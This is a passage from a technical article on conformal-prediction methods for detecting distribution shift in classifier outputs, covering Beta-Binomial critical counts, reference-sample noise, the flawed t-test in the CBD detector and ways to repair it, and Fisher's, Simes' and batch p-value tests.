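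| Reference size $n$ | Actual false-alarm rate at 72 | Exact critical count | False-alarm rate at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.8% | 69 | 3.9% |
| 999 | 4.1% | 72 | 4.1% |
| 9,999 | 3.5% | 72 | 3.5% |

The operator can also set the lowest acceptable batch coverage first and then look for a threshold. Zwart finds the least conservative threshold at which an unshifted batch reaches that coverage with a stated probability. In the simulations, thresholds chosen this way kept the share of batches that fell short just under 10%. With the usual conformal threshold for 90% coverage and 500 reference scores, about 41.5% of batches fell short.

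CBD counts a batch exactly at the limit as a violation, but Zwart does not. For 90% coverage in a batch of 100, the lowest acceptable count under Zwart's rule is 90. The formula printed in *Conformal Tradeoffs* gives 91, although the published simulation results match 90. The formula rounds $0.9m$ down and adds one, where $m$ is the batch size, so its result is one higher than Zwart's whenever $0.9m$ is a whole number. An implementation should round $0.9m$ up to the nearest whole number instead.

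### Batch noise and reference noise

Two batch inputs are slightly correlated because both face the same threshold. Bates and colleagues prove that when there is no shift, any function of one conformal p-value has a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$ with the same function of another. Whether an input passes is such a function. Write $p = a/(n+1)$ for the average coverage. A single pass-or-fail outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, and each of the $m$ outcomes is correlated with $m-1$ others, so the variance of batch coverage is

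$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1+m}{n+2}.$$

The first factor is the binomial variance. The second shows how much the uncertainty in the threshold adds, and it is roughly $1 + m/n$ when the reference sample is large. We can also write the variance as a sum:

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{n+1}{m(n+2)} + \frac{1}{n+2}\right).$$

The first term is the average batch noise, which shrinks as the batch size $m$ grows. The second is reference noise, which doesn't depend on $m$. The two are equal when $m = n+1$, and reference noise is larger for batches above that size.

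In the running example, reference noise adds 1% to the variance and raises the standard deviation from 4.00 to 4.02 percentage points. If the operator instead tests 100,000 photographs at once against the same 10,000 reference photographs, the binomial standard deviation is 0.13 points, but the correct one is 0.42. A binomial test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would then have a rate of about 31%. A larger batch does not solve this, because the remaining error comes from the reference sample.

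In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiments, the largest batch has 1,000 images and the reference sample has 49,000, so reference noise adds at most about 2% to the variance. The high violation rates in the first table are therefore almost entirely due to batch noise. Giving SGC more reference data would raise these rates, because the bound would move closer to the true coverage and leave an even smaller margin.

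### How large the reference sample should be

As the batch grows, its coverage approaches the true coverage for the threshold in use. Marques F. uses this limit to calculate how many reference scores are needed to bring the true coverage close to its nominal value. The following numbers of scores achieve this for 95% of reference samples.

| Nominal coverage | Within 0.05 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.005 |
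|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 6,142 | 24,581 |
| 85% | 189 | 4,893 | 19,587 |
| 90% | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
| 95% | 29 | 1,806 | 7,278 |

A 90% threshold needs 3,448 reference scores for its true coverage to fall within one percentage point of 90% with 95% probability. Raising that probability to 99% increases the requirement to 5,958 scores. Coverage varies most near 50%, where a normal approximation gives about 9,600 scores for the same precision at 95% probability. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 scores for most purposes, which typically puts the true coverage of a 90% threshold between 88% and 92%.

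These recommendations suit an operator who wants to know the coverage of a threshold. For testing a batch, the ratio of the reference sample size $n$ to the batch size $m$ is a better guide. When this ratio is ten, reference noise adds about 10% to the variance and 5% to the standard deviation. At that ratio, batches of 100 need 1,000 reference scores, and batches of 1,000 need 10,000. With fewer reference scores, the Beta-Binomial critical count still keeps the average false-alarm rate correct, but the detector has less power.

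Thresholds that nearly all inputs pass need more care, because the share that fails is small and its relative error is large. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of this share is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of reference scores and $\alpha$ is the nominal share. With 1,600 reference scores, a nominal failure share of 10% is very unlikely to exceed 12% in reality, but a nominal 1% could well exceed 1.5%. Some guarantees are impossible with very small reference samples. A formula from Zwart shows that at least 22 scores are needed for any threshold taken from them to guarantee 90% true coverage with 90% confidence.

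### The average false-alarm rate and the rate for one reference sample

The Beta-Binomial false-alarm rate is an average over reference samples, as are the probabilities for a single conformal p-value. If an operator keeps one reference sample for months, their false-alarm rate depends on the true coverage at that sample's threshold.

Bates and colleagues calculate how far the two rates can differ in large samples. Their result covers tests that add up some function of the conformal p-values, which includes counting passes. Let $\gamma = m/n$, and suppose that the test ignores reference noise and aims for a 5% false-alarm rate. Given the reference sample, the actual rate is approximately

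$$\bar\Phi\big(1.645 + \sqrt{\gamma}\,W\big),$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $W$ is a standard normal variable that represents the luck of the reference sample. Averaged over $W$, the rate is $\bar\Phi(1.645/\sqrt{1+\gamma})$.

The Beta-Binomial correction brings this average back to 5% by replacing 1.645 with $1.645\sqrt{1+\gamma}$. The last column of the table makes this replacement.

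| $m/n$ | Average rate, uncorrected | Rate that one reference sample in ten exceeds, uncorrected | Rate that one reference sample in ten exceeds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% | 14.2% |

Bates and colleagues give the uncorrected figures for a ratio of 3, and the others follow from the same formulas. When the batch is as large as the reference sample, the corrected test's false-alarm rate averages 5% across operators, but very few operators have a rate near 5%. Half have a rate below about 1%, and one in ten has a rate above 14.8%.

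With 10,000 reference photographs and batches of 100, the difference is modest. If each operator tests one batch a day, one in ten would have more than about 23 false alarms a year, compared with the nominal 18.

Researchers in other fields have raised the same concern. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of a guarantee that averages over calibration sets, since a hospital with an unlucky set may get poor coverage. In industrial quality control, engineers set the limits of a control chart from an initial sample, and *Design and implementation of distribution-free Phase-II charting schemes* warns that bias in that sample can cause very high rates of early false alarms.

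The lower bound on true coverage gives the operator a way to control the rate for the reference sample in use. Let $b$ be a bound that holds for at least $1-\delta$ of reference samples. When it holds, each independent batch input passes with probability at least $b$, so

$$\Pr(N \le k \mid \text{reference sample}) \le \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(m, b) \le k\big).$$

The operator picks the largest $k$ for which the right-hand side is at most 5%. At least $1-\delta$ of operators who follow this rule have a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Like the bound, this argument holds only if the scores are independent.

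In the running example, the stronger guarantee with $\delta = 0.01$ gives a bound of about 79.1% and lowers the critical count from 72 photographs to 71. Today's batch still raises an alarm.

Bates and colleagues' more general method adjusts the conformal p-values so that they are valid at every level simultaneously for at least $1-\delta$ of reference samples. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 0.1$, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. An operator who needs only one threshold can avoid some of the resulting loss of power by using the binomial rule.

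The same rule can turn a single SGC bound into a test. For the ImageNet detector with a bound of 50%, the test signals a shift when the count in a batch of 100 is 41 or lower, and its false-alarm rate is at most 4.4% whenever the bound holds. CBD uses a threshold of 50 to count violations.

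## Adding up violations over several thresholds

CBD measures how far a batch's coverage falls short at ten thresholds, averages the shortfalls, and uses a t-test to decide whether the average is large enough to raise an alarm. Using ten thresholds is a good idea, but the t-test gives too many false alarms at the batch sizes that Bar-Shalom and colleagues study.

### Why one threshold is not enough

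Bar-Shalom and colleagues illustrate the need for several thresholds with ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs from outside the ImageNet distribution. They fit a detector to the image classifier ResNet50 and test it on a batch of 1,000 of these photographs. The batch satisfies the bound at a coverage of 90%, so a detector with only that threshold would not detect the shift. At lower coverages the batch violates the bounds, and the largest shortfall is near a coverage of 40%.

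A threshold with 90% coverage separates the tenth of ordinary images with the least confident predictions from the rest. If a shift turns very confident predictions into moderately confident ones, few images cross that threshold, but many more cross a stricter one.

The threshold that best reveals a shift depends on the shift, so an operator who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose the best threshold in advance. In *Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) trained a simple classifier to separate two clouds of points centred at −5 and 5. When they moved the centres inwards to −4 and 4, the largest shortfall was at a coverage of about 70%.

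Bar-Shalom and colleagues also varied the number of thresholds. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a shifted batch a higher score than an unshifted one, averaged over seven batch sizes. Their detector did relatively poorly with one threshold and best with ten thresholds and $\delta = 0.01$. With 100 thresholds, the choice of $\delta$ mattered less.

### The statistic V

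To fit CBD, the operator runs SGC with ten target coverages, from 10% to 91% in steps of 9 percentage points. The operator keeps the ten resulting pairs of bound $b_j$ and threshold $\theta_j$.

When a batch arrives, the detector computes its coverage $\hat c(\theta_j)$ at each threshold and then

$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max\big(0,\; b_j - \hat c(\theta_j)\big).$$

A bound that the batch respects contributes zero. The sum is still divided by ten, however many bounds the batch violates.

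Here is an invented batch of 100 photographs, tested against the ImageNet detector with its 49,000 reference images.

| Bound | Photographs that pass | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0 |
| 19% | 18 | 1 |
| 28% | 25 | 3 |
| 37% | 33 | 4 |
| 46% | 41 | 5 |
| 55% | 50 | 5 |
| 64% | 60 | 4 |
| 73% | 71 | 2 |
| 82% | 83 | 0 |
| 91% | 92 | 0 |

The shortfalls add up to 24 points, so $V = 0.024$.

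A simpler detector could count the violations. This batch has seven. The count ignores size, so a shortfall of one point counts as much as a shortfall of five. The count is also a weaker signal than it might seem, because an image that passes a strict threshold also passes all the looser ones, so violations tend to occur at consecutive thresholds.

We can estimate how often each violation count occurs without a shift. The ten thresholds divide the scores into eleven intervals, each containing about an eleventh of $P$. For simplicity, we assume that each bound equals the true coverage. We subtract the expected number of batch images in each interval from the actual number, then add up these differences from the top interval downwards. The batch violates a bound each time the running total is negative after one of the first ten intervals.

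The eleven differences sum to zero, and without a shift every order of them is about equally likely. We can arrange them in a circle and start the running total at each interval in turn. Each negative total is a violation, and it occurs at a point where the cumulative sum is lower than at the starting point. If there are no ties, the lowest starting point gives zero violations, the next lowest gives one, and the highest gives ten. Every count from zero to ten therefore has a probability of about $1/11$.

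Seven or more violations would then occur in about 36% of unshifted batches, and all ten in about 9%. SGC's safety margin reduces these figures somewhat, but a high count is still not strong evidence of a shift.

### Adding over-coverage

$V$ measures only coverage that is too low. In the experiment with two clouds, moving the centres outwards to −6 and 6 made the classifier more confident, which violated the upper bounds but not the lower ones. To cover both cases, Bar-Shalom and colleagues run SGC-UP at the same ten targets, which gives a second set of thresholds $\theta_j^{\text{up}}$ and upper bounds $b_j^{\text{up}}$. They define

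$$V^{\text{up}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max\big(0,\; \hat c(\theta_j^{\text{up}}) - b_j^{\text{up}}\big)$$

and add the two statistics. The *sum of violations*, $V + V^{\text{up}}$, also responds to a change in spread. If a batch has too many very high scores and too many very low ones, the first group raises $V^{\text{up}}$ and the second raises $V$.

### The t-test and its premises

CBD uses a one-sample t-test to decide whether $V$ is large enough to raise an alarm. For a batch of $m$ images, $V$ is the average of $10m$ values, one for each combination of image and threshold. At a violated threshold, the value is $b_j - 1$ if the image passes and $b_j$ if it fails. At the other thresholds, it is zero. The test divides $V$ by its standard error, estimated from the $10m$ values. The null hypothesis is $V = 0$, and the alternative is $V > 0$.

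Bar-Shalom and colleagues justify this test with two arguments, neither of which works here. The first is that all the bounds should hold when nothing has changed, which would make $V$ zero. The second is that an average of far more than 30 values is nearly normal.

By the circle argument, only about one in eleven unshifted batches meets all ten bounds if the bounds equal the true coverages. $V$ can never be negative, so chance excesses do not offset chance shortfalls. By a normal approximation, $V$ averages about 0.014 in unshifted batches of 100 tested against the ImageNet detector. The null hypothesis of the t-test is therefore false even when there is no shift.

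The values are also far from independent. CBD uses the t-test from the Python library SciPy, whose documentation describes the input as a sample of independent observations. But CBD supplies 1,000 values from 100 images, and a single unconfident image can fail all ten thresholds. If all ten bounds are violated, the 1,000 values give an estimate of the average only about as precise as 180 independent values would.

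The third difficulty is that CBD uses the batch itself to choose which terms to keep. It drops the thresholds where coverage happened to be high and tests the rest as though they had been fixed beforehand. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) demonstrates a similar problem on particle-collision data: an analyst who tries several classifiers and several tests on the same data, then keeps the most striking result, gets too many false alarms.

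The test treats shortfalls at different thresholds as separate evidence, although they may come from the same few images. For example, if a batch falls one standard error short of the bound at one threshold and meets the other nine bounds, the t-statistic is about 1 and the p-value about 0.16. If it falls one standard error short at all ten, the t-statistic is about 3.1 and the p-value about 0.001.

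### How many false alarms the t-test gives

Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate at a fixed significance level. The following estimate is a new approximation based on their formula for $V$. Readers could check it by running the released code on unshifted batches.

Suppose a batch violates all ten bounds of the ImageNet detector, with $n = 49{,}000$ and $m = 100$. The average of $b_j(1-b_j)$ over these bounds is 0.183, so the 1,000 values have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.183} = 0.428$. The t-test estimates the standard error of their average as $0.428/\sqrt{1000} = 0.0135$. At the 5% level, it rejects when the average shortfall exceeds $1.645 \times 0.0135 \approx 0.022$.

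To find how much the average really varies, we can look at each image as a whole. Let $h$ be the share of the ten thresholds that an image passes. The batch's average coverage over the ten thresholds is the average of $h$ over its 100 images. For nested thresholds with coverages $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(h) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sum_{l=1}^{10}\big(\min(c_j, c_l) - c_j c_l\big) \approx 0.101.$$

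The standard deviation of average coverage is therefore $\sqrt{0.101/100} \approx 0.032$, more than twice the t-test's estimate.

SGC's safety margin makes false alarms slightly less likely. Averaged over the ten thresholds, the true coverage is about 0.006 above the bound, so average coverage has to fall about $0.022 + 0.006 = 0.028$ below its expected value to cause a false alarm. That is 0.89 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls that far below its mean about 19% of the time.

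| Batch size $m$ | Average shortfall needed for an alarm | Standard deviation of average coverage | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.0070 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 1% |

A nominal 5% test thus gives a false alarm in roughly one unshifted batch in five when $m = 100$, and in about one in ten when $m = 1{,}000$. The true rates are probably a few points higher, because the calculation lets high coverage at one threshold offset low coverage at another, whereas CBD drops the terms with high coverage, which makes an alarm more likely. With batches of several thousand images or more, the safety margin outweighs the error in the t-test, and the false-alarm rate falls below 5%.

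The invented batch above shows the problem. The t-test gives it a p-value of about 0.025, so CBD raises an alarm. But its average coverage is 48.4%, only 0.85 standard deviations below the expected 51.1%. About one unshifted batch in five has an average that low.

Using more thresholds raises the t-test's false alarm rate. With 100 thresholds, a batch of 100 images produces 10,000 values, and the estimated standard error shrinks by a factor of about three, but the coverage of the batch varies as much as before. By the same calculation, at least a third of unshifted batches would cause an alarm. The two-sided version has a high false alarm rate even with ten thresholds, because chance deviations in both directions add to the sum. In unshifted batches of 100, the sum of violations averages about 0.028, which is above the cut-off, so probably more than half of these batches would cause an alarm.

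The 2022 version of the detector did not drop any terms. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the average coverage over all the thresholds, fifteen for ImageNet, with the average bound. By the same method, its false-alarm rate for batches of 100 is about 18%, so most of the error comes from counting each image many times. They checked one unshifted batch of synthetic data and got a p-value near 1. That batch had 50,000 points, as many as the reference sample. At that size the safety margin is about ten times the t-test's standard error, so we should expect a p-value near 1, and the check doesn't show how the test behaves on batches of 100.

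They also state that their detector gives significantly fewer false alarms than its competitors. Their evidence is a precision-recall score, which they obtain by varying the significance level. This kind of score, like AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks shifted batches above unshifted ones, so a detector can score well and still have the wrong false-alarm rate at a nominal 5%. The published comparisons therefore don't depend on the t-test being accurate, but an operator who sets the level to 5% needs an accurate t-test to get the false-alarm rate they expect.

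### Three ways to repair the test

The operator can keep $V$ and replace only the t-test. One way is to simulate how $V$ behaves without a shift, which requires no images. Without ties, neither the joint distribution of the ranks nor SGC's final ranks and bounds depend on how the scores are distributed, so uniform random numbers can stand in for the scores:

1. Draw $n$ uniform numbers as a mock reference sample, sort them, and take the ten at SGC's final ranks as thresholds.
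2. Draw $m$ more as a mock batch and compute its $V$ with the stored bounds.
3. Repeat both steps 9,999 times, with a new mock reference sample each time.
4. Add one to the number of mock values at least as large as the real $V$, and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* suggests the same kind of simulation to sharpen its own cut-offs. For the ImageNet detector and batches of 100, a normal approximation gives a correct 5% cut-off for $V$ of about 0.047. The invented batch has $V = 0.024$, well below the cut-off. Like the Beta-Binomial critical count, the simulated cut-off controls the false-alarm rate averaged over reference samples, but with 490 reference images for each batch image, the rate for a given reference sample differs little from that average. If scores tie, the operator needs to break the ties at random in the real data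 as well.

Another repair is to compare the new batch with held-out batches of real images. The operator could fit the bounds on 39,000 images and divide the other 10,000 into 100 batches. The p-value of a new batch is then $(1 + k)/101$, where $k$ is the number of held-out batches with at least as large a $V$. The method works with any statistic, including the t-test's own p-value, and despite any quirks in the code or the scores. If new photographs arrive in bursts, the held-out batches can consist of bursts too, provided that whole batches are exchangeable. The drawbacks are a smaller sample for fitting and a coarse p-value, which can't go below about 0.01 with 100 held-out batches.

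The operator can also drop $V$ and run an exact test at each threshold, using the Beta-Binomial distribution. The Bonferroni correction sets each of the ten tests at the 0.5% level and remains valid however strongly the tests depend on each other. At the threshold with a 55% bound, the critical count for a batch of 100 is about 42, and 50 of the invented photographs passed, so this test raises no alarm. An alarm identifies the threshold responsible, which helps when looking for the cause. But the correction does not account for the overlap between nested thresholds, so it is stricter than necessary and can miss a modest shortfall spread over many thresholds.

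For most operators, simulation is the best of the three. It keeps the statistic that performed well in the experiments, uses the whole reference sample for fitting, and takes little computation. Held-out batches are better when the operator has reason to doubt that individual images are exchangeable.

### From ten thresholds to the classical tests

Suppose the operator uses every reference score as a threshold, with the reference coverage as the bound and no safety margin. A batch image passes the thresholds at or below its score, so the share it passes is its rank among the reference scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The batch's average coverage over all thresholds is therefore the average scaled rank of its images, which is about one-half without a shift.

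If the batch falls short at every threshold, no term is dropped, and

$$V \approx \frac12 - \text{average rank of the batch}.$$

This is the rank-sum test in another form. The average rank is the number of pairs in which the batch score is higher, divided by $nm$. Magnani and colleagues write the same statistic as a function of the average conformal p-value. If there are no ties and the p-value is defined as earlier, the number of pairs is $(n+1)\sum_i p_i - m$, where the sum runs over the batch.

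The 2022 detector was thus close to a rank-sum test on a coarse grid of thresholds, because it kept all its terms, but it used the wrong cut-off. The later $V$ differs from the rank-sum statistic only when a batch satisfies some of the bounds. For example, if a shift raises confidence on half the images and lowers it on the other half, the average rank may stay at one-half, but $V$ omits the excess at high thresholds and still includes the shortfall at low ones.

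Taking the largest shortfall instead of the average gives the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* provides a cut-off for this gap that is valid at any sample size. With $\tau = nm/(n+m)$,

$$\Pr(\text{largest gap} > \lambda) \le \left[1 + \frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda\tau}{\sqrt{n+m}}\right]e^{-2\tau\lambda^2}$$

for $\lambda$ below 1. For $n = 49{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the right-hand side reaches 5% at a gap of about 12.8 percentage points. The largest shortfall in the invented batch is five points below a bound, or just under six points below the reference coverage.

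An average suits a shift that lowers confidence slightly across most images, because this produces modest gaps at many thresholds. A maximum suits a shift that changes scores only within a narrow range, which may produce a large gap at a few thresholds and almost none elsewhere. Bar-Shalom and colleagues leave open whether a weighted average or another statistic would detect more than $V$ does. One natural weighting would divide each shortfall by its standard deviation. In a batch of 100, a three-point shortfall is one standard deviation at 10% coverage but 0.6 standard deviations at 50%, and $V$ gives both the same weight.

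Magnani and colleagues cite a 1953 result by Lehmann that no rank test has more power than the rank-sum test against one kind of weak shift. Stated for low confidence, the shift replaces a small share $\theta$ of the scores with the lower of two independent ordinary scores. This lowers the average rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by $\theta/6$, because the lower of two uniform numbers averages one-third instead of one-half. With batches of 100 and a large reference sample, the 5% cut-off is a drop of about 0.047, so the test has a power of one-half when the shift affects about 28% of the images.

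## Combining conformal p-values into one test for the batch

A batch of 100 photographs has 100 conformal p-values, each computed from one photograph's rank among the reference scores. To decide whether to raise an alarm, the operator has to combine them into one number. One option is the average p-value, which is close to the statistic $V$ from the previous section. Other combinations respond to quite different shifts. Any combination must account for the dependence between the p-values, which arises because they share one reference sample.

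### How the p-values in a batch depend on each other

Suppose the five reference scores are again 0.62, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, and today's first photograph scores 0.78, which gives it a p-value of 3/6. Its score splits the gap between 0.74 and 0.81 in two, so there are now seven gaps. By the same argument as for the number of passes, the next photograph's score is equally likely to land in any of them. Two of the seven gaps give a p-value of 3/6, so the next photograph gets that value with probability 2/7 and each of the other five values with probability 1/7.

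The same thing happens if the second p-value copies the first with probability 1/7 and is otherwise a fresh draw from the six values. With $n$ reference scores, the probability of copying is $1/(n+2)$, which explains the correlation that Bates and colleagues found.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* extends the argument to the whole batch. The $n$ reference scores form $n+1$ gaps, and each of the $m$ batch scores falls into one of them. Without a shift or ties, every possible list of counts per gap has the same probability, $1/\binom{n+m}{m}$. If an operator had only one reference score and 100 photographs, the number of photographs below that score would be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the p-values were independent, it would be about 50. With 10,000 reference scores, the counts behave almost as if the p-values were independent.

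This joint distribution depends only on $n$ and $m$, so an operator can find the cut-off for any combination of p-values by simulating unshifted batches, as with $V$. Some combinations don't need simulation, because Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of ordinary inputs have *positive regression dependence*, which means that a higher p-value for one ordinary input can only make high p-values for the others more likely. This happens because a high p-value suggests that the reference scores are low, and low reference scores raise every p-value in the batch.

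### Fisher's sum of logarithms

Fisher's combination test, from 1925, uses

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i.$$

A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to $F$, 0.01 adds 9.2 and 0.0001 adds 18.4. If the p-values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, $F$ would have a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For a batch of 100, its mean would be 200 and its 5% critical value would be 234.0.

The correlation between conformal p-values multiplies the variance of $F$ by about $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma = m/n$. An obvious correction is to divide $F$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, but Bates and colleagues point out that this makes the test too strict, because it shrinks the mean as well as the spread. Their correction stretches only the distance between the mean and the critical value. It raises an alarm when

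$$F \ge 2m + \sqrt{1+\gamma}\,\big(\chi^2_{2m,\,0.95} - 2m\big),$$

where $\chi^2_{2m,\,0.95}$ is the ordinary 5% critical value. With 1,000 reference scores, the new critical value for a batch of 100 is $200 + 1.049 \times 34.0 = 235.7$. With 100 reference scores, it is $200 + 1.414 \times 34.0 = 248.1$.

The correction is exact only in the limit of large samples, and Bates and colleagues checked it with 100,000 reference scores. In small samples, a second effect works in the opposite direction: no conformal p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, which caps each term of $F$ and lowers its mean below $2m$. With 100 reference scores and a batch of 100, the mean is 193.6 instead of 200. The rates below are new estimates based on the mean, variance and skewness of $F$ under the joint distribution described above.

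| Reference size $n$ | False-alarm rate at 234.0 | Corrected critical value | False-alarm rate at that value | Critical value for a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 235.7 | 4.4% | 234.3 |
| 100 | 7% | 248.1 | 2.5% | 238.5 |

With 1,000 reference scores, the two effects nearly cancel, and the uncorrected test has almost the intended false-alarm rate. With 100, the large-sample theory predicts a 12% false-alarm rate for the uncorrected test, but the actual rate is about 7%, so the correction is too large. An operator with a few hundred reference scores or fewer should simulate the critical value.

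### P-values that hold for one reference sample

All these rates are averages over reference samples. For operators who keep one reference sample for a long time, the adjustment mentioned earlier produces what Bates and colleagues call *calibration-conditional p-values*.

For a fixed reference sample, the chance that an ordinary photograph gets a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ or less is the share of $P$ below the $i$-th lowest reference score. Without ties, this share is distributed across reference samples like the $i$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform random numbers. Bates and colleagues choose limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $n$ shares are at or below their limits. They then replace each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. For at least $1-\delta$ of reference samples, the new p-values are valid at every level. Once the reference sample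 is fixed, the p-values of independent photographs are independent, so the operator can use Fisher's test with its ordinary critical value.

The loss of power depends on the limits used. The simplest limits add the same margin, $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$, to every p-value. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.039, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.04 and extreme photographs no longer stand out. Limits based on a generalised form of Simes' inequality raise it only to 0.0046, but they inflate moderately small p-values more. With these limits, a single input tested at a nominal 5% has an actual false-alarm rate of at most about 3.75%, even with a very large reference sample. Bates and colleagues prefer a third version, which takes the smaller of the Simes limit and a large-sample limit at each rank and uses simulation to keep the overall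 guarantee.

Experiments with this version used public outlier-detection datasets, with at most 2,000 reference scores and batches of ten. Half of the inputs in each contaminated batch were outliers. Fisher's test detected the following shares of the contaminated batches.

| Dataset | Ordinary p-values | Calibration-conditional p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 98% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 81% |
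| Mammography | 60% | 33% |
| Forest cover | 18% | 13% |

The loss is small where the outliers are easy to detect and large where they are not. Some power is lost because the adjusted p-values are valid for any later use, including tests of individual photographs. An operator who needs only Fisher's test can raise its critical value instead. A formula from Bates and colleagues multiplies the critical value's distance above $2m$ by $1 + 0.78\sqrt{\gamma}$ when $\delta = 0.1$ and the level is 5%. For a batch of 100, the critical value becomes 242.4 with 1,000 reference scores and 260.5 with 100. In large samples, nine in ten operators who use this formula have a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

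### Simes' test

Simes' test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and computes

$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{i}\; \frac{m}{i}\,p_{(i)}.$$

At the 5% level, a batch of 100 triggers an alarm if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0005, or its two smallest are at most 0.001, or its three smallest are at most 0.0015, and so on. If the p-values are independent and uniform, $p_{\text{Simes}}$ is also uniform. Positive regression dependence can only make small values of $p_{\text{Simes}}$ less likely, so the test needs no correction for the shared reference sample.

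One very strange photograph is enough to trigger this test if the reference sample is large enough. The smallest possible p-value, $1/(n+1)$, must be at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 reference scores. With 1,000 reference scores, at least two photographs must score below the entire reference sample. With 100, at least 20 photographs must, so the test cannot detect rare outliers.

Bates and colleagues simulated batches of ten inputs with 1,000 reference scores and five moderately unusual inputs in each contaminated batch. Fisher's test detected nearly all of the contaminated batches. Simes' test and the harmonic mean of the p-values, which both rely on a few very small values, detected none. Those two methods were at a disadvantage because testing 100 batches together required a stricter cut-off than testing one. But the result is consistent with Magnani and colleagues' recommendation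 to use Simes' test for rare, strong signals and Fisher's for many weak ones.

They also warn against methods designed to be valid under any dependence between the p-values. Simes' test is valid for conformal p-values and at least as powerful as all such methods. It can be improved by simulating from the known joint distribution of the p-values, which gives a slightly less strict cut-off.

### Counting the p-values above a cut-off

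A simpler statistic counts the p-values above a fixed cut-off $\lambda$:

$$T = \#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}.$$

Statisticians associate this count with John Storey, who used it to estimate the share of outliers in a collection. Ordinary inputs have p-values above $\lambda$ with probability $1-\lambda$, so if outliers never do, an estimate of their share is

$$\hat\pi = 1 - \frac{T}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

If $\lambda = r/(n+1)$, a photograph's p-value is above $\lambda$ exactly when at least $r$ reference scores are at or below its score, so that it passes a threshold set at the $r$-th lowest reference score. $T$ is therefore the number of photographs that pass. It has the Beta-Binomial distribution when nothing has changed, and the test is the same as the single-threshold coverage test. In the running example, 71 of 100 photographs pass a threshold with 80% coverage, so the estimated share of outliers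 is $1 - 71/80$, or about 11%.

The count ignores how far a photograph falls below the threshold, so a few very unusual photographs barely change it. It works well when a shift pushes many inputs across that particular threshold.

### One order statistic of the batch

The coverage test fixes a reference score and counts the batch scores below it. An operator can also fix a rank in the batch, such as the median, and count the reference scores below that photograph. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, call the result a *batch conformal p-value*. They treat high scores as suspicious. With low scores suspicious instead, let $t$ be the number of reference scores below the $\eta$-th lowest batch score. The p-value is then

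$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \frac{\binom{j+\eta-1}{\eta-1}\binom{n+m-j-\eta}{m-\eta}}{\binom{n+m}{m}}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ reference scores lie below the chosen batch score when there is no shift. The denominator counts the ways to place $m$ batch scores among $n+m$ positions. If $j$ reference scores lie below the chosen batch score, that score occupies position $j+\eta$. The $\eta-1$ lower batch scores can take any of the $j+\eta-1$ positions below it, and the $m-\eta$ higher ones can take any of the positions above it.

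For example, suppose three photographs score 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88 against the five reference scores, and the operator chooses the median, so $\eta = 2$. There are $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ equally likely arrangements.

| Reference scores below the batch median | Arrangements | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 6 = 6$ | 0.11 |
| 1 | $2 \times 5 = 10$ | 0.29 |
| 2 | $3 \times 4 = 12$ | 0.50 |
| 3 | $4 \times 3 = 12$ | 0.71 |
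| 4 | $5 \times 2 = 10$ | 0.89 |
| 5 | $6 \times 1 = 6$ | 1 |

The batch median is 0.70 and one reference score, 0.62, lies below it, so the p-value is $16/56$, or 0.29.

The coverage test gives the same number. The batch median is below 0.74, the second-lowest reference score, exactly when at least two of the three photographs fail a threshold of 0.74, so that at most one passes. The Beta-Binomial formula with $n = 5$, $r = 2$ and $m = 3$ gives this a probability of $96/336$, or 0.29. In general, the $\eta$-th lowest batch score is below the $r$-th lowest reference score if and only if at most $m-\eta$ photographs pass a threshold set at that reference score.

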